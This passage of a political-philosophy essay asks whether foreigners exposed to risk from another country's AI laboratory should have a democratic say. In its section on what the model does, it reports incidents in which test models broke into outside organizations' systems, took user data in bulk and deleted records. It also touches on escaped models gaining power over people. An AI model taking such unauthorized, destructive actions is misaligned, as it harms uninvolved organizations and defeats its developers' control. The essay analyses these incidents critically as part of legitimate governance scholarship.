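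An external limit, such as a treaty that lets foreign inspectors stop a training run, could take away part of A's power. A's present safety law binds the laboratory, but it does not limit A in this way because A can repeal it. Lovett and Pettit would probably judge a treaty differently. Clear rules that A could not break or rewrite alone might satisfy Lovett's test, whoever wrote them. Pettit's test would also require Mara to have some share in controlling those rules, perhaps through a government in B that she helps to elect.

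If the limit worked well enough, Mara would no longer be under the laboratory's power or A's, and she would lose this ground for claiming a say in A's decisions. Domination therefore supports the claim that A must either accept effective limits on its power to endanger her or give her some control over how it uses that power.

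## What separates being under power from being affected

Treating A's unchecked ability to endanger Mara as power over her has an awkward consequence. Governments and companies can seriously harm foreigners in countless ways. If every such ability counts as power, the factual-power reading turns into the all-affected principle:

1. On the factual-power reading, a person is subject to any agent that has effective power over them.
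2. An agent has effective power over a person if it can make a serious difference to that person's life.
3. Anyone whose decisions could seriously affect a person can make such a difference.
4. So everyone whom an agent's decisions could seriously affect is its subject.

The result would be one of the broadest forms of the all-affected principle, because people can be under a power that nobody uses. As Andrić describes it, Goodin defends a similar version that includes anyone whom any available option could make better or worse off, even if nobody had put that option on the agenda.

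This would not trouble someone who already accepts the all-affected principle. But the factual-power reading would lose its link with self-government, because it would imply that the US Congress governs every foreign exporter it could ruin with a tariff. Calling Mara a subject would mean only that the laboratory could seriously affect her, which is not in dispute. To avoid this, a defender has to reject premise 2 and explain what power involves beyond the ability to cause a serious effect.

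In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) doubts that coercion, at least, differs from other effects in the way that matters. Coercion can damage people's autonomy by bending their will, but other effects can also damage it by reducing their options, sometimes drastically. If we object to coercion because it damages autonomy, the same objection seems to apply to those effects.

### Six ways to tell power from effect

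Five cases help to test the possible answers:

- **Price rise:** A's government taxes wheat exports to pay for pensions. Bread costs more in B, though B can also buy wheat elsewhere.
- **Pollution:** A factory in A, with a government license, empties solvents into a river. Villagers downstream in B drink the water.
- **Robbery:** A robber with a gun demands someone's wallet.
- **Siege:** An enemy army surrounds a town and shells it to make it surrender.
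- **Mara's exposure:** A laboratory in A trains a model that could cause a catastrophe in B.

The robbery victim and the townspeople are clearly under someone's power, while the bread buyers seem merely affected. The villagers are a harder case, but they seem closer to the townspeople, since they depend on the factory for their safety. Mara's case is in dispute, so a filter is not wrong just because it includes or excludes her, though it can still do so for a bad reason.

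One possible filter is **intention**: an agent has power over people only if it means to affect them. This correctly excludes the people in B affected by the price rise, because A wanted money for pensions and did not care what bread cost in B. But it also excludes the villagers, because the factory's owners don't mean to poison anyone. If the owners started dumping the same solvents out of spite, the villagers would become their subjects even though the effect on their water was the same. We could require only that the agent foresee the effect, but that would include the people in B, because A's finance ministry can foresee the rise in bread prices.

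Another possible filter is **direction at particular people**. The robber picks out a victim, so this filter correctly counts the victim as under the robber's power. But the army's gunners don't know who lives in the houses they hit, and the townspeople still seem to be under the army's power. Laws also apply to whoever fits a description, so requiring named targets would exclude most legislation.

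**Control over options** handles the river case better, because the factory decides whether the villagers have safe water to drink, even though it wants nothing from them. But this filter also lets in the wheat tax, the most important case to exclude, because the tax takes away options too. A family in B that could afford both bread and schoolbooks may now have to choose between them.

Defenders of the all-affected principle often rely on **severity**. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, counts only effects on two essential interests: self-development, which means developing the abilities people need to realize their potential, and self-determination, which means governing one's own life, alone and together with others. The more a decision affects these interests, the stronger the claim to a say. This test classifies the siege correctly and excludes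 trivial effects, such as finding that a movie has sold out. But the poorest families in B may already spend most of their income on food, and for them a higher price of bread could be disastrous. It would be just as disastrous if a drought had raised the price, so a severe effect need not involve anyone's power.

Some theorists look for an **ongoing relation**. Andrić quotes Eva Erman, who would include people subject to political power "systematically and over time". This filter fits the villagers, whose health depends on the factory year after year. It fits the siege poorly, because the townspeople are under the army's power from the day it arrives. It may also include the bread buyers again if B has bought A's wheat for fifty years. In a paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), Goodin argues that it made sense for neighbors to vote together because they had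 frequent, wide-ranging, deep and predictable dealings with each other. People now have such dealings with others far away, so he thinks the franchise should extend to them too.

The philosopher Nancy Fraser proposes a **shared governance structure** as the test. In *Scales of Justice* (2009), she rejects the all-affected principle, arguing that everything affects everyone. She holds instead that people have standing as subjects of justice in relation to any structure that sets the ground rules for their interaction, including states but also bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Fraser is asking who is owed justice, a broader question than who should vote, but her test could serve as a filter here. It handles the price rise well, because the bread buyers could have a claim against the bodies that make world trade rules without becoming subjects of A whenever it changes a tax.

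Fraser's test works less well for Mara. If no international body regulates frontier models, she and the laboratory share no governance structure that covers the danger. A could keep it that way by refusing to sign a treaty, and she would be in the same danger. Fraser could reply that the international system is itself a governance structure, because its rules of sovereignty let A regulate its laboratories as it likes. That is a good reply, but everyone lives under those rules, so the test would no longer exclude anyone.

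The table shows whether each filter places the person under the power of the agent in the case.

| Filter | Price rise | Pollution | Robbery | Siege | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direction at particular people | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Control over options | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severity | For the poorest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ongoing relation | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably |
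| Shared governance structure | No | No | No | No | No, unless the rules of sovereignty count |

No single filter excludes the price rise while including the pollution, the robbery and the siege. Combining them does not help much, since requiring all six would exclude every case and requiring at least one would include every case. All six leave out what affected people can do about the decision, which matters in Andrić's counterexamples.

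### Andrić's counterexamples

Andrić argues that the all-subjected principle picks out the wrong people, whether being subject means being legally bound or being exposed to coercion. He tests each version against considered judgments, which are widely shared judgments about particular cases that people have reason to think correct. In one case, Lazyland has adopted the traffic laws of its neighbor, Bureaucracia. Andrić says both versions fail here because they would give Lazyland's people an undeserved vote on Bureaucracia's speed limit. He compares them to a man who has decided to copy everything someone else does. The copier would prefer a blue hat but will buy a red one if the other man does, yet the other man does not have to consult him before buying a hat.

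To save the version based on legal bindingness, Gustaf Arrhenius suggested that perhaps only Lazyland's own law binds its drivers, who consult Bureaucracia's rules just to find out what that law requires. Andrić replies that lawyers in Lazyland would treat the adopted rules as binding law. He also doesn't think it helps to count only rules that bind people directly. A judge's sentence binds people only because another law gives the judge the power to pass it, yet it still needs democratic authorization.

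A better reply is that a rule can bind people its maker never addressed. Beckman counts people as subjects only if a body addresses them, and Bureaucracia's parliament addresses only its own drivers when it sets a speed limit. So the case counts against legal bindingness but not against Beckman's version of the legal-authority reading.

The version based on coercion is compatible with the original story, because Bureaucracia enforces its law only at home, so Andrić adds the visiting police. A defender could say that these officers enforce only the Lazyland law that adopted the rules. But by the same reasoning, Bureaucracia's police at home would be enforcing only their constitution, because their traffic law is valid only under it, and the Bureaucracians would lose the vote on their own speed limit.

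The best reply to Andrić's case is that the Lazylanders are free to send the police home. Suppose Bureaucracia took away that freedom by threatening to blockade their ports if they tried. The officers, the fines and the speed limit would be the same, but it would now seem reasonable for the Lazylanders to demand a say. The demand was unreasonable before because they controlled the arrangement. Andrić's case therefore does not count against the view that people are subjects only when they lack control over the power they are under.

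Andrić also considers a version that gives people a say only in the decisions of a state to which they are *normally* subject. This excludes the Lazylanders, because Bureaucracia normally has no authority over them. He rejects it because it would also exclude them if Bureaucracia imposed its traffic law on Lazyland and sent its police uninvited. The version can also include too many people. If a federal law exempted one member state, that state's citizens could still vote on it, because other federal laws normally bind them. Both objections seem right.

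### From subjection to law back to affectedness

The legal-authority reading can also become more like the all-affected principle. Goodin and Arrhenius give the most favorable account they can of what it means to be subject to a law, and conclude that the all-subjected principle still needs support from the all-affected principle.

In an earlier version of the article, printed in Bowman's volume, Goodin and Arrhenius begin with the idea that people are subject to a law if a court could apply it to them should they break it. They then apply the narrow and wide readings separately to a law's conditions. Some conditions set the jurisdiction, such as being in Sweden, and others belong to the content of the rule, such as driving a car. The reading that comes closest to existing electorates is narrow about jurisdiction and wide about content:

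> For every person: *if* they are within the jurisdiction, *then* they are required to comply if they meet the law's other conditions.

On this mixed reading, everyone in Sweden is required to wear a seat belt if they drive. Swedes who never drive are therefore subject to the law and get a vote on it, but the fisherman in Peru does not get one. If both conditions were narrow, Swedes who never drive would lose their vote.

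Goodin and Arrhenius point out that it is circular to choose this reading because it fits existing electorates and then praise the principle for fitting them. The reading doesn't quite fit them anyway, because some laws apply to people everywhere and many residents are not citizens. It is also unclear how soon, and how surely, a law must apply to someone for them to count as subject to it. American men must register for a possible draft at 18, so a 17-year-old knows the law will apply to him within a year. A Swedish ban on residents running betting sites would apply to an Australian who runs one only if she moved to Sweden.

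Subjection to a whole legal system comes in degrees too. A tourist may be under South Africa's laws for two weeks, but someone who spends six months there every year seems to have a real claim to a vote. David Miller suggests giving a vote to people subject to a "significant proportion" of a country's laws. Goodin and Arrhenius reply that counting laws makes little sense, because a parliament can impose the same duties in one long statute or ten short ones. We could give more weight to the laws that matter most to a person, but then we would be asking how much the laws *affect* that person.

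Goodin and Arrhenius add that some of a government's most important decisions, such as going to war, leaving a treaty or declaring a state of emergency, are not laws. Citizens should surely have some control over such decisions, even before any law requires them to enlist or pay a war tax. For this reason, Goodin and Arrhenius treat the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, perhaps an especially important part, and hold that the all-affected principle must also supplement it.

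The example of war only partly supports that conclusion. It shows that people can have a claim to a say in a decision that does not require them to do anything. But a government that takes its country to war also exercises power over its citizens, because it exposes them to deadly danger that they cannot easily escape. Their claim could rest on that power, in which case the all-subjected principle would need a broader account of subjection and might not need the all-affected principle.

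It is also doubtful that everyone subject to a decision is affected by it in the ordinary sense. A law that bans genocide anywhere in the world applies to the fisherman but makes no difference to his life. Goodin and Arrhenius could answer that the law affects an interest people have in not being given orders without a say. That seems plausible, but if orders are an especially important way of affecting people, we still need to know what makes them special and whether a power to endanger people shares that feature.

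### Narrowing the all-affected principle

One could also start from the all-affected principle and narrow it. Fung and Gray report that some contributors to their volume, including Goodin, Warren and Gray, explore the principle as a foundation for democracy, while Valentini and others reject it in that role. It could also serve more modestly as an early warning. When a decision harms people who have no influence over it, that would be a reason to investigate, though the problem might turn out to be a violation of rights or something else.

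Warren compares the two principles and makes two criticisms of the all-subjected principle. First, it treats democratizing states as the main task, although even powerful states no longer control much of what shapes their citizens' lives. Second, because it starts from a harm to be avoided, illegitimate subjection, it gives no account of what people can achieve by governing themselves together. Warren would instead identify the people whose essential interests a problem affects, then design an institution that answers to them if none yet does. They could have a say through legal standing, protest or an advocacy group as well as a vote.

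The first criticism applies to theories that tie subjection to state law, but not to the factual-power reading, under which people can be subject to a company or a laboratory. Warren's own view is close to that reading, since he says effects matter when they undermine self-determination or self-development, and describes such effects as amounting to domination or oppression. The two views could still differ over the price rise. If more expensive bread threatened a family's essential interests, Warren's principle would seem to give its members some say, even if A had little control over what they ate.

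Warren answers Nozick's case of the four suitors by saying that letting them help decide whom the woman marries would override her self-determination. That is surely right, but a rejected suitor's hopes for his own life may also be at stake, so the severity of the effect cannot explain why the choice is hers. Warren has to assume that it is.

In *Making the All‐Affected Principle Safe for Democracy*, James Lindley Wilson, who raised the naked tyranny objection, tries to limit the all-affected principle by the relations between persons. This limit looks promising for the suitors and the bread buyers, since a person can suffer from someone's decision without being that person's inferior. But it is hard to say which relations count. If people must already share institutions or a common life, Mara and the besieged townspeople are excluded. If one party's power over the other is enough, Mara and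 the townspeople are included, but we still need to distinguish power from effect.

Gray accepts something like the second option. As Fung and Gray describe his chapter, he argues that influence should follow the relationships of power that make harmful decisions possible, rather than the decisions or their effects. This fits the river case, where the villagers have a complaint even in a year when the factory dumps nothing, because it could start again at any time.

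Valentini is skeptical of the search for a general principle. In 2016 she was an Italian citizen living in Britain, and she could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the American presidential election. Being left out of the referendum bothered her more, even though the American result seemed likely to affect her more. She doubts that subjection explains this. Both countries prohibited her from stealing on their territory, under threat of punishment, so any difference seems to lie in how likely each country's law was to affect her. She explains her reaction partly by feasibility, since Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas letting the whole world vote for the American president would be unworkable. She also felt that Britain might be unilaterally changing the terms on which she had moved there.

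Her second explanation sounds like a complaint about power. Britain could put her right to keep living in her home at risk, and she had no vote on whether it would. The United States had no comparable control over that right, however much its election mattered to her. So the example is evidence against measuring subjection by the number of commands someone receives, but it does not show that being under power is just a matter of being affected.

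### Is there a stable middle position?

The cases suggest a narrower account of power than premise 2 offers. An agent has power over a person when:

1. it can knowingly decide whether to harm that person or expose them to serious danger;
2. the decision threatens something they have a claim to be secure in, such as their life, their bodily safety or their basic liberties; and
3. neither they nor anyone acting for them can avoid the threat at a reasonable cost or make the agent change course.

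Conditions 1 and 3 come largely from the republican idea of domination. Together, the three conditions include the robbery and the siege. They also include the pollution if the villagers have no other water and B cannot make A stop the factory. They exclude the Lazylanders as long as the Lazylanders can send the police home, and the bread buyers if B can buy enough wheat elsewhere or subsidize bread. If A were the only seller of a medicine that people in B needed to stay alive, the conditions could include those people, and probably should. Mara is under A's power on this account if B can neither protect her nor influence A's safety rules.

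Condition 2 excludes the suitors. The woman can disappoint them and they cannot stop her, but nobody is entitled to marry another person. Miklosi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, complains that arguments for global democracy based on affected interests do not specify clearly enough what is wrong with being affected. This account identifies the wrong more specifically, as leaving something people are entitled to at another's mercy.

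But democratic theory alone cannot determine what people are entitled to. Someone who thinks everyone has a right to affordable food may find condition 2 met in the wheat case, while someone who recognizes only a right against violence will not. They could agree on everything A can do and still disagree about who is under its power. And condition 3 is a matter of degree, since the bread buyers come closer to being under A's power each time another supplier stops selling.

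Neither problem turns the position into the all-affected principle. It still excludes people who are greatly affected if they can avoid the effects, if someone can check the agent on their behalf, or if they had no claim to be spared. It is therefore a stable middle position between being addressed by law and being affected. But its boundary is less sharp than that of the group a law addresses, and its link with self-government is weaker, because the factory can poison the villagers without governing them. Accepting it also means giving up the hope, which drew many theorists to the all-subjected principle, that facts about law or force could settle who belongs in the demos without first settling what people owe one another.

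## Foreign AI risk tested against each reading

"Foreign AI risk" covers the actions of several agents. A laboratory decides to train a model and later to release it. Its government decides whether to permit this, on what conditions, and sometimes whether to help pay for it. The model may then do harm abroad, because someone directs it to or because nobody can stop it. Mara, who lives in country B and has no vote in country A, could be subject to one of these agents but not another.

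For each of them, we can ask whether anyone claims a right to Mara's obedience, whether anyone coerces her in the narrow sense, and whether anyone has unchecked power over her. The last question uses the account of power above. For now, we assume that the danger is serious and that B can do little about it.

### What the laboratory decides

The laboratory does have subjects, since Beckman lists corporations among the bodies that claim authority to regulate conduct, and the laboratory's managers expect its engineers to follow instructions. But when the laboratory decides to train a model, it instructs nobody outside the company, so for Mara the decision is private in Beckman's sense. The decision doesn't coerce her either, but it does give the laboratory power over her, within the limits that A's government sets.

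How the laboratory releases the model can change who holds that power. If it keeps the model on its own computers and sells access, it can withdraw the model when something goes wrong. Once it publishes the weights, it can't stop people who have downloaded them from running the model. The laboratory then has much less power over Mara than before, although she is in no less danger. Any say she had in the decision to publish would have to come before the release.

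### What the government decides

A's laboratory rules require nothing of Mara, but the government has final control over her exposure as long as it can stop the project.

A subsidy is different because withholding it could protect Mara only if the project would collapse without the money. In that case, the people who set A's budget also decide how much danger she is in. Taxpayers in A, unlike Mara, can complain that the government forces them to pay for the project.

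### What the model does

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. One model got into a security company's database. Another took user data in bulk from a company and deleted records.

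These organizations received no order they could have obeyed or defied, and the models were only trying to complete the exercises. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned and reckless, but it found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to hide what the models had done. The incidents are a real example of effective power over strangers without any claim to their obedience. On the legal-authority reading, the break-ins did not make the organizations Anthropic's subjects, wherever they were based.

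It is less clear that Anthropic dominated them, because it did not know that the models were online. It did know that it was testing models on hacking tasks without the safeguards in its released products, and that outsiders' safety depended on keeping those models isolated. That is probably enough to show negligence, and perhaps enough to show that it had power over the outsiders. Ignorance is a weaker excuse now, because any developer who runs such tests knows that the isolation can fail. The harm was small compared with a catastrophe, and the incidents are little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

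A model that escaped permanently might itself have power over Mara. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a superintelligent system that people have put in charge of some area of government. Such a system could dominate people even if it were perfectly benevolent. To contest an exercise of power, people must be able to tell when it is arbitrary, and they may be unable to judge a system far more intelligent than they are.

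Rost's system would hold binding authority, so the people under it could be its subjects on the legal-authority reading, provided enough of them accepted its right to rule. An escaped model that simply took things would claim no such right, so Beckman's test would leave out the people under it, as it does the residents of occupied Poland.

| Decision or act | Claim to authority over Mara? | Coercion of Mara? | Unchecked power over Mara? |
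|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trains the model | No, it instructs only its staff | No, it wants nothing from her and uses no force | Yes, within the government's limits |
| Laboratory releases the model | Only if she becomes a user | No, for the same reasons | Yes, but much less once it has published the weights |
| Government permits or limits the project | No, its rules address the laboratory | No, it neither threatens her nor authorizes force against her | Yes, because it can stop the project |
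| Government subsidizes the project | No, a grant gives her no orders | No, it coerces only its own taxpayers | Only if the project depends on the money |
| Someone uses the model to harm people abroad | No, unless that person claims a right to rule | Yes, if that person threatens or attacks her | Yes, that person has it |
| Model does harm that nobody can stop | No, unless it claims a right to rule | Only if the model is an agent and threatens or attacks her | Perhaps the model has it, but the laboratory no longer does |

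### Looking for a hidden claim to authority

Someone who prefers the legal-authority reading but thinks Mara should have a say could look for a claim to authority that the table misses.

**Terms of service** are the most visible candidate. A company that sells access to a model sets rules for its users and usually reserves the right to change them. If Mara opens an account, and enough users accept the company's right to set these rules, she is arguably its subject. But the rules govern only her use of the product and impose no duties on her concerning the next training run. Her sister, who has never opened an account, faces the same danger, and Mara would still face it if she closed her account.

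**A permission is also a legal rule**, and it changes the position of people other than the one who receives it. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld showed that legal positions come in pairs. If Ann has a right that Bob stay off her land, Bob has a duty to stay off it. If the law leaves Bob free to cross, Ann has no right that he stay off. Likewise, when A's law leaves the laboratory free to train its model, it also denies Mara any right under that law to have the laboratory refrain.

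This is true, but it doesn't make her a subject. Lacking a right doesn't require her to do anything, and she can go on campaigning against the laboratory without disobeying anyone. The argument would also apply to every legal permission. If shops in A may open on Sundays, then Mara has no right under A's law that they stay closed, but nobody would say this makes her a subject of A.

The argument is stronger if it includes the laws that protect the laboratory. A's trespass law applies to Mara only if she travels to A, but a law against hacking can apply to her at home. In *United States v. Ivanov* (2001), a federal court in Connecticut held that American computer-fraud law covered a man who had been in Russia when he broke into a Connecticut company's computers. A law like this would forbid Mara to break into the laboratory's computers from B to stop the training run. Unless it had an exception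 for emergencies, it would also be an exclusionary reason in Raz's sense, because it would require her not to treat the danger, however great, as a reason to break in.

So A does claim authority over Mara here, at least if a state can address people abroad by directing a rule at them and being prepared to apply it. Beckman would deny that it can. Even if it can, Mara gets a say only in the hacking law. She could argue, for example, that the law should excuse people who break in to prevent a catastrophe.

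A defender could answer that the two laws belong together, because A's laws allow the laboratory to endanger Mara and forbid her to stop it. This is the best argument for including her on the legal-authority reading, and it identifies something objectionable in her position. But if A repealed the hacking law, she would no longer be subject to A's authority and would be in just as much danger. Most people can't break into a laboratory's computers, so it would be strange if their claim to a say in its safety depended on whether the law let them try.

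**The denial of a remedy** concerns foreigners more directly. In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide was the plant's majority owner. Victims sued in the United States, but in 1986 a federal judge in New York dismissed the cases because he considered India a more suitable place for them. Union Carbide settled in India in 1989 for $470 million. A state could go further and bar all foreigners by law from suing its AI developers in its courts.

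Such a law would take away an option Mara would otherwise have, but it would not command her to do anything. It would direct judges to dismiss her case. She would break no law by filing it, just as someone who applies for a job without the required degree breaks no law. B's courts could still hear her claim, and if she won, they could seize whatever the laboratory owned in B. A treaty might prevent that. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear liability, for example, generally only the courts of the country where an accident happened can hear claims. But B would then have helped take away her remedy by joining the treaty.

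On Beckman's definition, authority gives people reasons for action, so this is not authority over Mara. But the definition may be too narrow. A court that declares a marriage void need not order the couple to do anything, yet it surely exercises authority over them. If claiming authority can mean claiming to settle what people's legal rights are, then A claims authority over Mara when it decides what the laboratory would owe her if it harmed her. This wider definition would have to cover only laws that single out a person or group, such as a bar on foreigners' lawsuits, in order to exclude the Sunday shops.

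With that change, the argument succeeds, and it is the only one of these that depends on harm from the laboratory. But it gives her a say only in the law on lawsuits. A could answer her complaint by letting foreigners sue on the same terms as citizens. That might do nothing to reduce the risk, and the right to sue would be useless if the catastrophe killed everyone.

### A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone

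Suppose a laboratory's decision adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone alive. Multiplying that probability by the world population of about 8.3 billion gives about 830,000 expected deaths. This is an average, not a forecast, since in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the decision kills nobody. Each person's added risk is about the same as an American's risk of dying in traffic in a year.

Most of the expected deaths are abroad, wherever the laboratory is:

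| Laboratory's country | Population | Expected deaths inside | Expected deaths outside | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 345 million | 34,500 | 795,500 | 96% |
| China | 1.4 billion | 140,000 | 690,000 | 83% |
| United Kingdom | 70 million | 7,000 | 823,000 | 99% |

If the laboratory is American, there are about 23 expected deaths abroad for every one at home.

These numbers make no difference on the legal-authority reading, because none of Beckman's four conditions involves harm or probability. If the laboratory were certain to kill everyone, billions of people would have an overwhelming complaint against it, but not as its subjects. A foreign company that has to file a form with an American agency has a better claim to be a subject than they do, even if the form protects nobody.

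A higher risk might lead A to give foreigners orders, such as telling foreign ships to stay away from an island where a dangerous project was under way. The sailors could then be subjects, but because of the order rather than the risk. They would also be subjects if A gave the same order to protect seabirds.

On the factual-power reading, the probability can matter because an agent has power over a person only if it can expose them to *serious* danger. Let *t* be the lowest probability of death that counts as serious. If the other conditions hold, Mara is under the laboratory's power if and only if it can impose a risk of at least *t* on her.

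| Greatest chance of killing everyone that the laboratory can impose | Expected deaths | Subject on the legal-authority reading? | Coerced? | Under unchecked power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | About 8 | No | No | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 830,000 | No | No | Depends on what counts as serious |
| 1 in 10 | 830 million | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Near certainty | About 8.3 billion | No | Arguably, if the laboratory goes ahead anyway | Yes |

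Whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is serious depends partly on whose risk we count. The 830,000 expected deaths make the decision very grave, but Mara's own risk seems the better measure, because power is a relation to a particular person. The laboratory would have no more power over her if the world had another billion people. People accept a similar risk from traffic every year, but they get to travel in return, and in a democracy they can vote for politicians who promise lower speed limits. Mara may get nothing from the model. It is reasonable to call the danger serious, though disagreeing wouldn't be an obvious mistake.

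The risk also adds up when a laboratory makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. If each decision carries an independent chance *p* of killing everyone, the chance that at least one of *n* decisions does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, a hundred decisions carry a risk of about 1 percent and a thousand carry about 9.5 percent. If *t* were 1 in 1,000, no single decision would reach it. But domination concerns what an agent is able to do, so we should count the risk from the whole series if the laboratory is free to carry it out.

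Some people in the industry think the risk is far higher than 1 in 10,000. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity." Scholz was speaking for himself. He gives no percentage, and the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability below one half. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong." Both were endorsing a bill to ban superintelligence, so their views may not be typical of their colleagues'.

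In a broader survey in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. The median answer to one version of the question was 5 percent, 500 times the figure in the example.

These estimates concern AI development as a whole, and one laboratory's decision may add only a small part of the total risk. If a competitor would have trained an equally dangerous model a month later, the decision might add almost nothing. So someone could accept Scholz's estimate and still doubt that any single laboratory has Mara in its power. It is harder to doubt that a government has this power if it can stop every laboratory in a country where much of the risk arises.

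### A ban that most of the people at risk could not vote on

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to stop American laboratories from building superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, it would do the following:

- ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity";
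- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules;
- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with a "corporate death penalty"; and
- commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements and measures such as export controls.

The bill has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress.

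The ban would reduce the danger to everyone in the world if it worked as intended, and much of that danger will remain if Congress rejects it. Congress will therefore help determine how exposed Mara is, although she, like about 96 percent of the people at risk, lives outside the United States, whose voters elect Congress.

The legal-authority reading has the odd result that Mara could claim a say in a law that protects her, but not in a decision to leave her unprotected. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill says that no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits. If a law's wording decides whom it covers, as Goodin has argued, then "no person" includes Mara, so she is subject to the ban and could claim a say in it. If Congress leaves the laboratories alone, it gives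 her no orders, so she has no claim.

American courts would probably prevent this, because they presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. A defender of the legal-authority reading could also say that the result isn't odd, because the reading was never meant to track danger. That is a fair defense, but it means we can't use the reading to decide who should have a say in how much danger people face.

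On the factual-power reading, it makes little difference whether the bill passes. Congress has power over Mara's exposure now, and it would keep that power after passing a ban because it could repeal the ban. The bill could also put more foreigners under American power. If the United States used export controls to enforce a worldwide ban, it could stop a laboratory in B by cutting off its supply of chips. Mara would then be safer because the United States had more control over her neighbors.

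An international agreement could reduce A's power in a way an ordinary statute can't, but the US government has been hostile to outside control. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump, in a speech to the UN General Assembly that September, repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. While that remains American policy, few governments can do much to protect their people from an American laboratory.

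Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. If China's inspectors could stop a dangerous training run, everyone would be safer, but Mara would depend on two foreign governments instead of one. Unless B also had some influence over the agreement, neither government would have to listen to her.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British lawmakers have proposed a ban too. British voters can choose a parliament that would pass it, but the law would not stop a laboratory in California. These voters may completely control their own country's AI policy and still have little control over the danger they face.

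### What scholars of AI governance say about inclusion

In "The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (*Current History*, 2025), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal write that because AI affects everyone, its development and use should arguably be under democratic control. This argument starts from the all-affected principle. But they add that who should have a say depends on why we value democracy and our reasons for extending it to AI.

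The two readings seem to lead to different conclusions about Mara because they rest on different reasons for valuing democracy. Someone who values democracy because people should help make the rules that claim to bind them has no reason to include her in decisions about the laboratory. But if democracy matters because it keeps people from living at another's mercy, there is a strong reason to include her, at least when nobody else can protect her.

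Erman and Furendal return to the question in a handbook chapter, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026). They complain that debates about global AI governance have emphasized ethical principles and largely neglected political legitimacy. The difference matters for Mara because a laboratory could follow an excellent code of ethics, written with people like her in mind, and she would still have no part in deciding what the code required or whether the laboratory had followed it.

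The laboratory might try to fix this itself, for example by publishing its safety tests and inviting comments from abroad. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal argue that companies can strengthen accountability and transparency in this way, but that they lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic. The power analysis supports a similar conclusion, because a company that chooses to listen to Mara can stop whenever it likes.

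One could also argue that only the laboratory's staff should have an equal part in its decisions. They have to follow the managers' orders, often can't easily leave, and share an enterprise with their colleagues. None of this is true of outsiders, so the company owes them at most a hearing. This argument is reasonable on the legal-authority reading, but it covers only the company's power over its own staff. The managers can endanger Mara without employing her, and she can't escape the danger by resigning.

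Another common proposal is to bring AI companies under the control of elected governments. This would give the people of A more power over the laboratory, and they might use it more carefully than its shareholders would. But A's voters would receive much of the tax revenue and many of the jobs, while almost all of the expected deaths would be elsewhere. They could democratically accept a risk that people in B would have refused, and Mara would be subject to their decision without having a vote in it.

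A more demanding view requires consent. Rost notes that prominent researchers consider building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent an impermissible imposition. If this means the consent of every person, a single refusal would stop the project, which gives Mara a veto rather than just a say. If it means the consent of humanity as a whole, someone has to decide how humanity gives it. A worldwide vote would include her, but it could go against her. On either version, her claim depends on whether other people are entitled to risk her life without asking, not on whether anyone has given her an order.

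## From being subject to having a say

A tourist who spends a week in Stockholm has to obey Swedish law, but hardly anyone thinks the tourist should vote in Swedish elections. Critics use such cases to argue that the all-subjected principle is absurd. Beckman replies that these cases refute the principle only if being a subject is a reason for inclusion that nothing can outweigh. So even if Mara is a subject of country A, we need further argument to show that she should have a vote there.

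### Why subjects may lack a vote

Beckman calls the principle a *conditional presumption* because it applies only if the body ought to be democratic for some other reason. A court gives binding orders to the two sides in a lawsuit, but nobody thinks they should vote on the verdict. If courts should not be democratic, being subject to one does not give the parties even a weak claim to a vote.

Where a body should be democratic, the principle works like the presumption of innocence, which holds until there is sufficient reason to set it aside. The tourist's short stay might be such a reason. Beckman prefers this to the view that subjection is only a *pro tanto* reason, which counts for something but perhaps not for much.

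An AI company may fail the condition. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), Dahl argued that if democracy is right for the state, it is right for companies too, because managers also make binding decisions for the people under them. Critics answer that workers can quit, that owners put up the money, and that elected governments can regulate the company. If the critics are right, Beckman's principle gives nobody a say inside the company, whether engineers or outsiders. On the factual-power reading, a laboratory that can endanger billions of people looks more like a government than an ordinary business does, which strengthens the case for democratic control, though a legislature could exercise that control.

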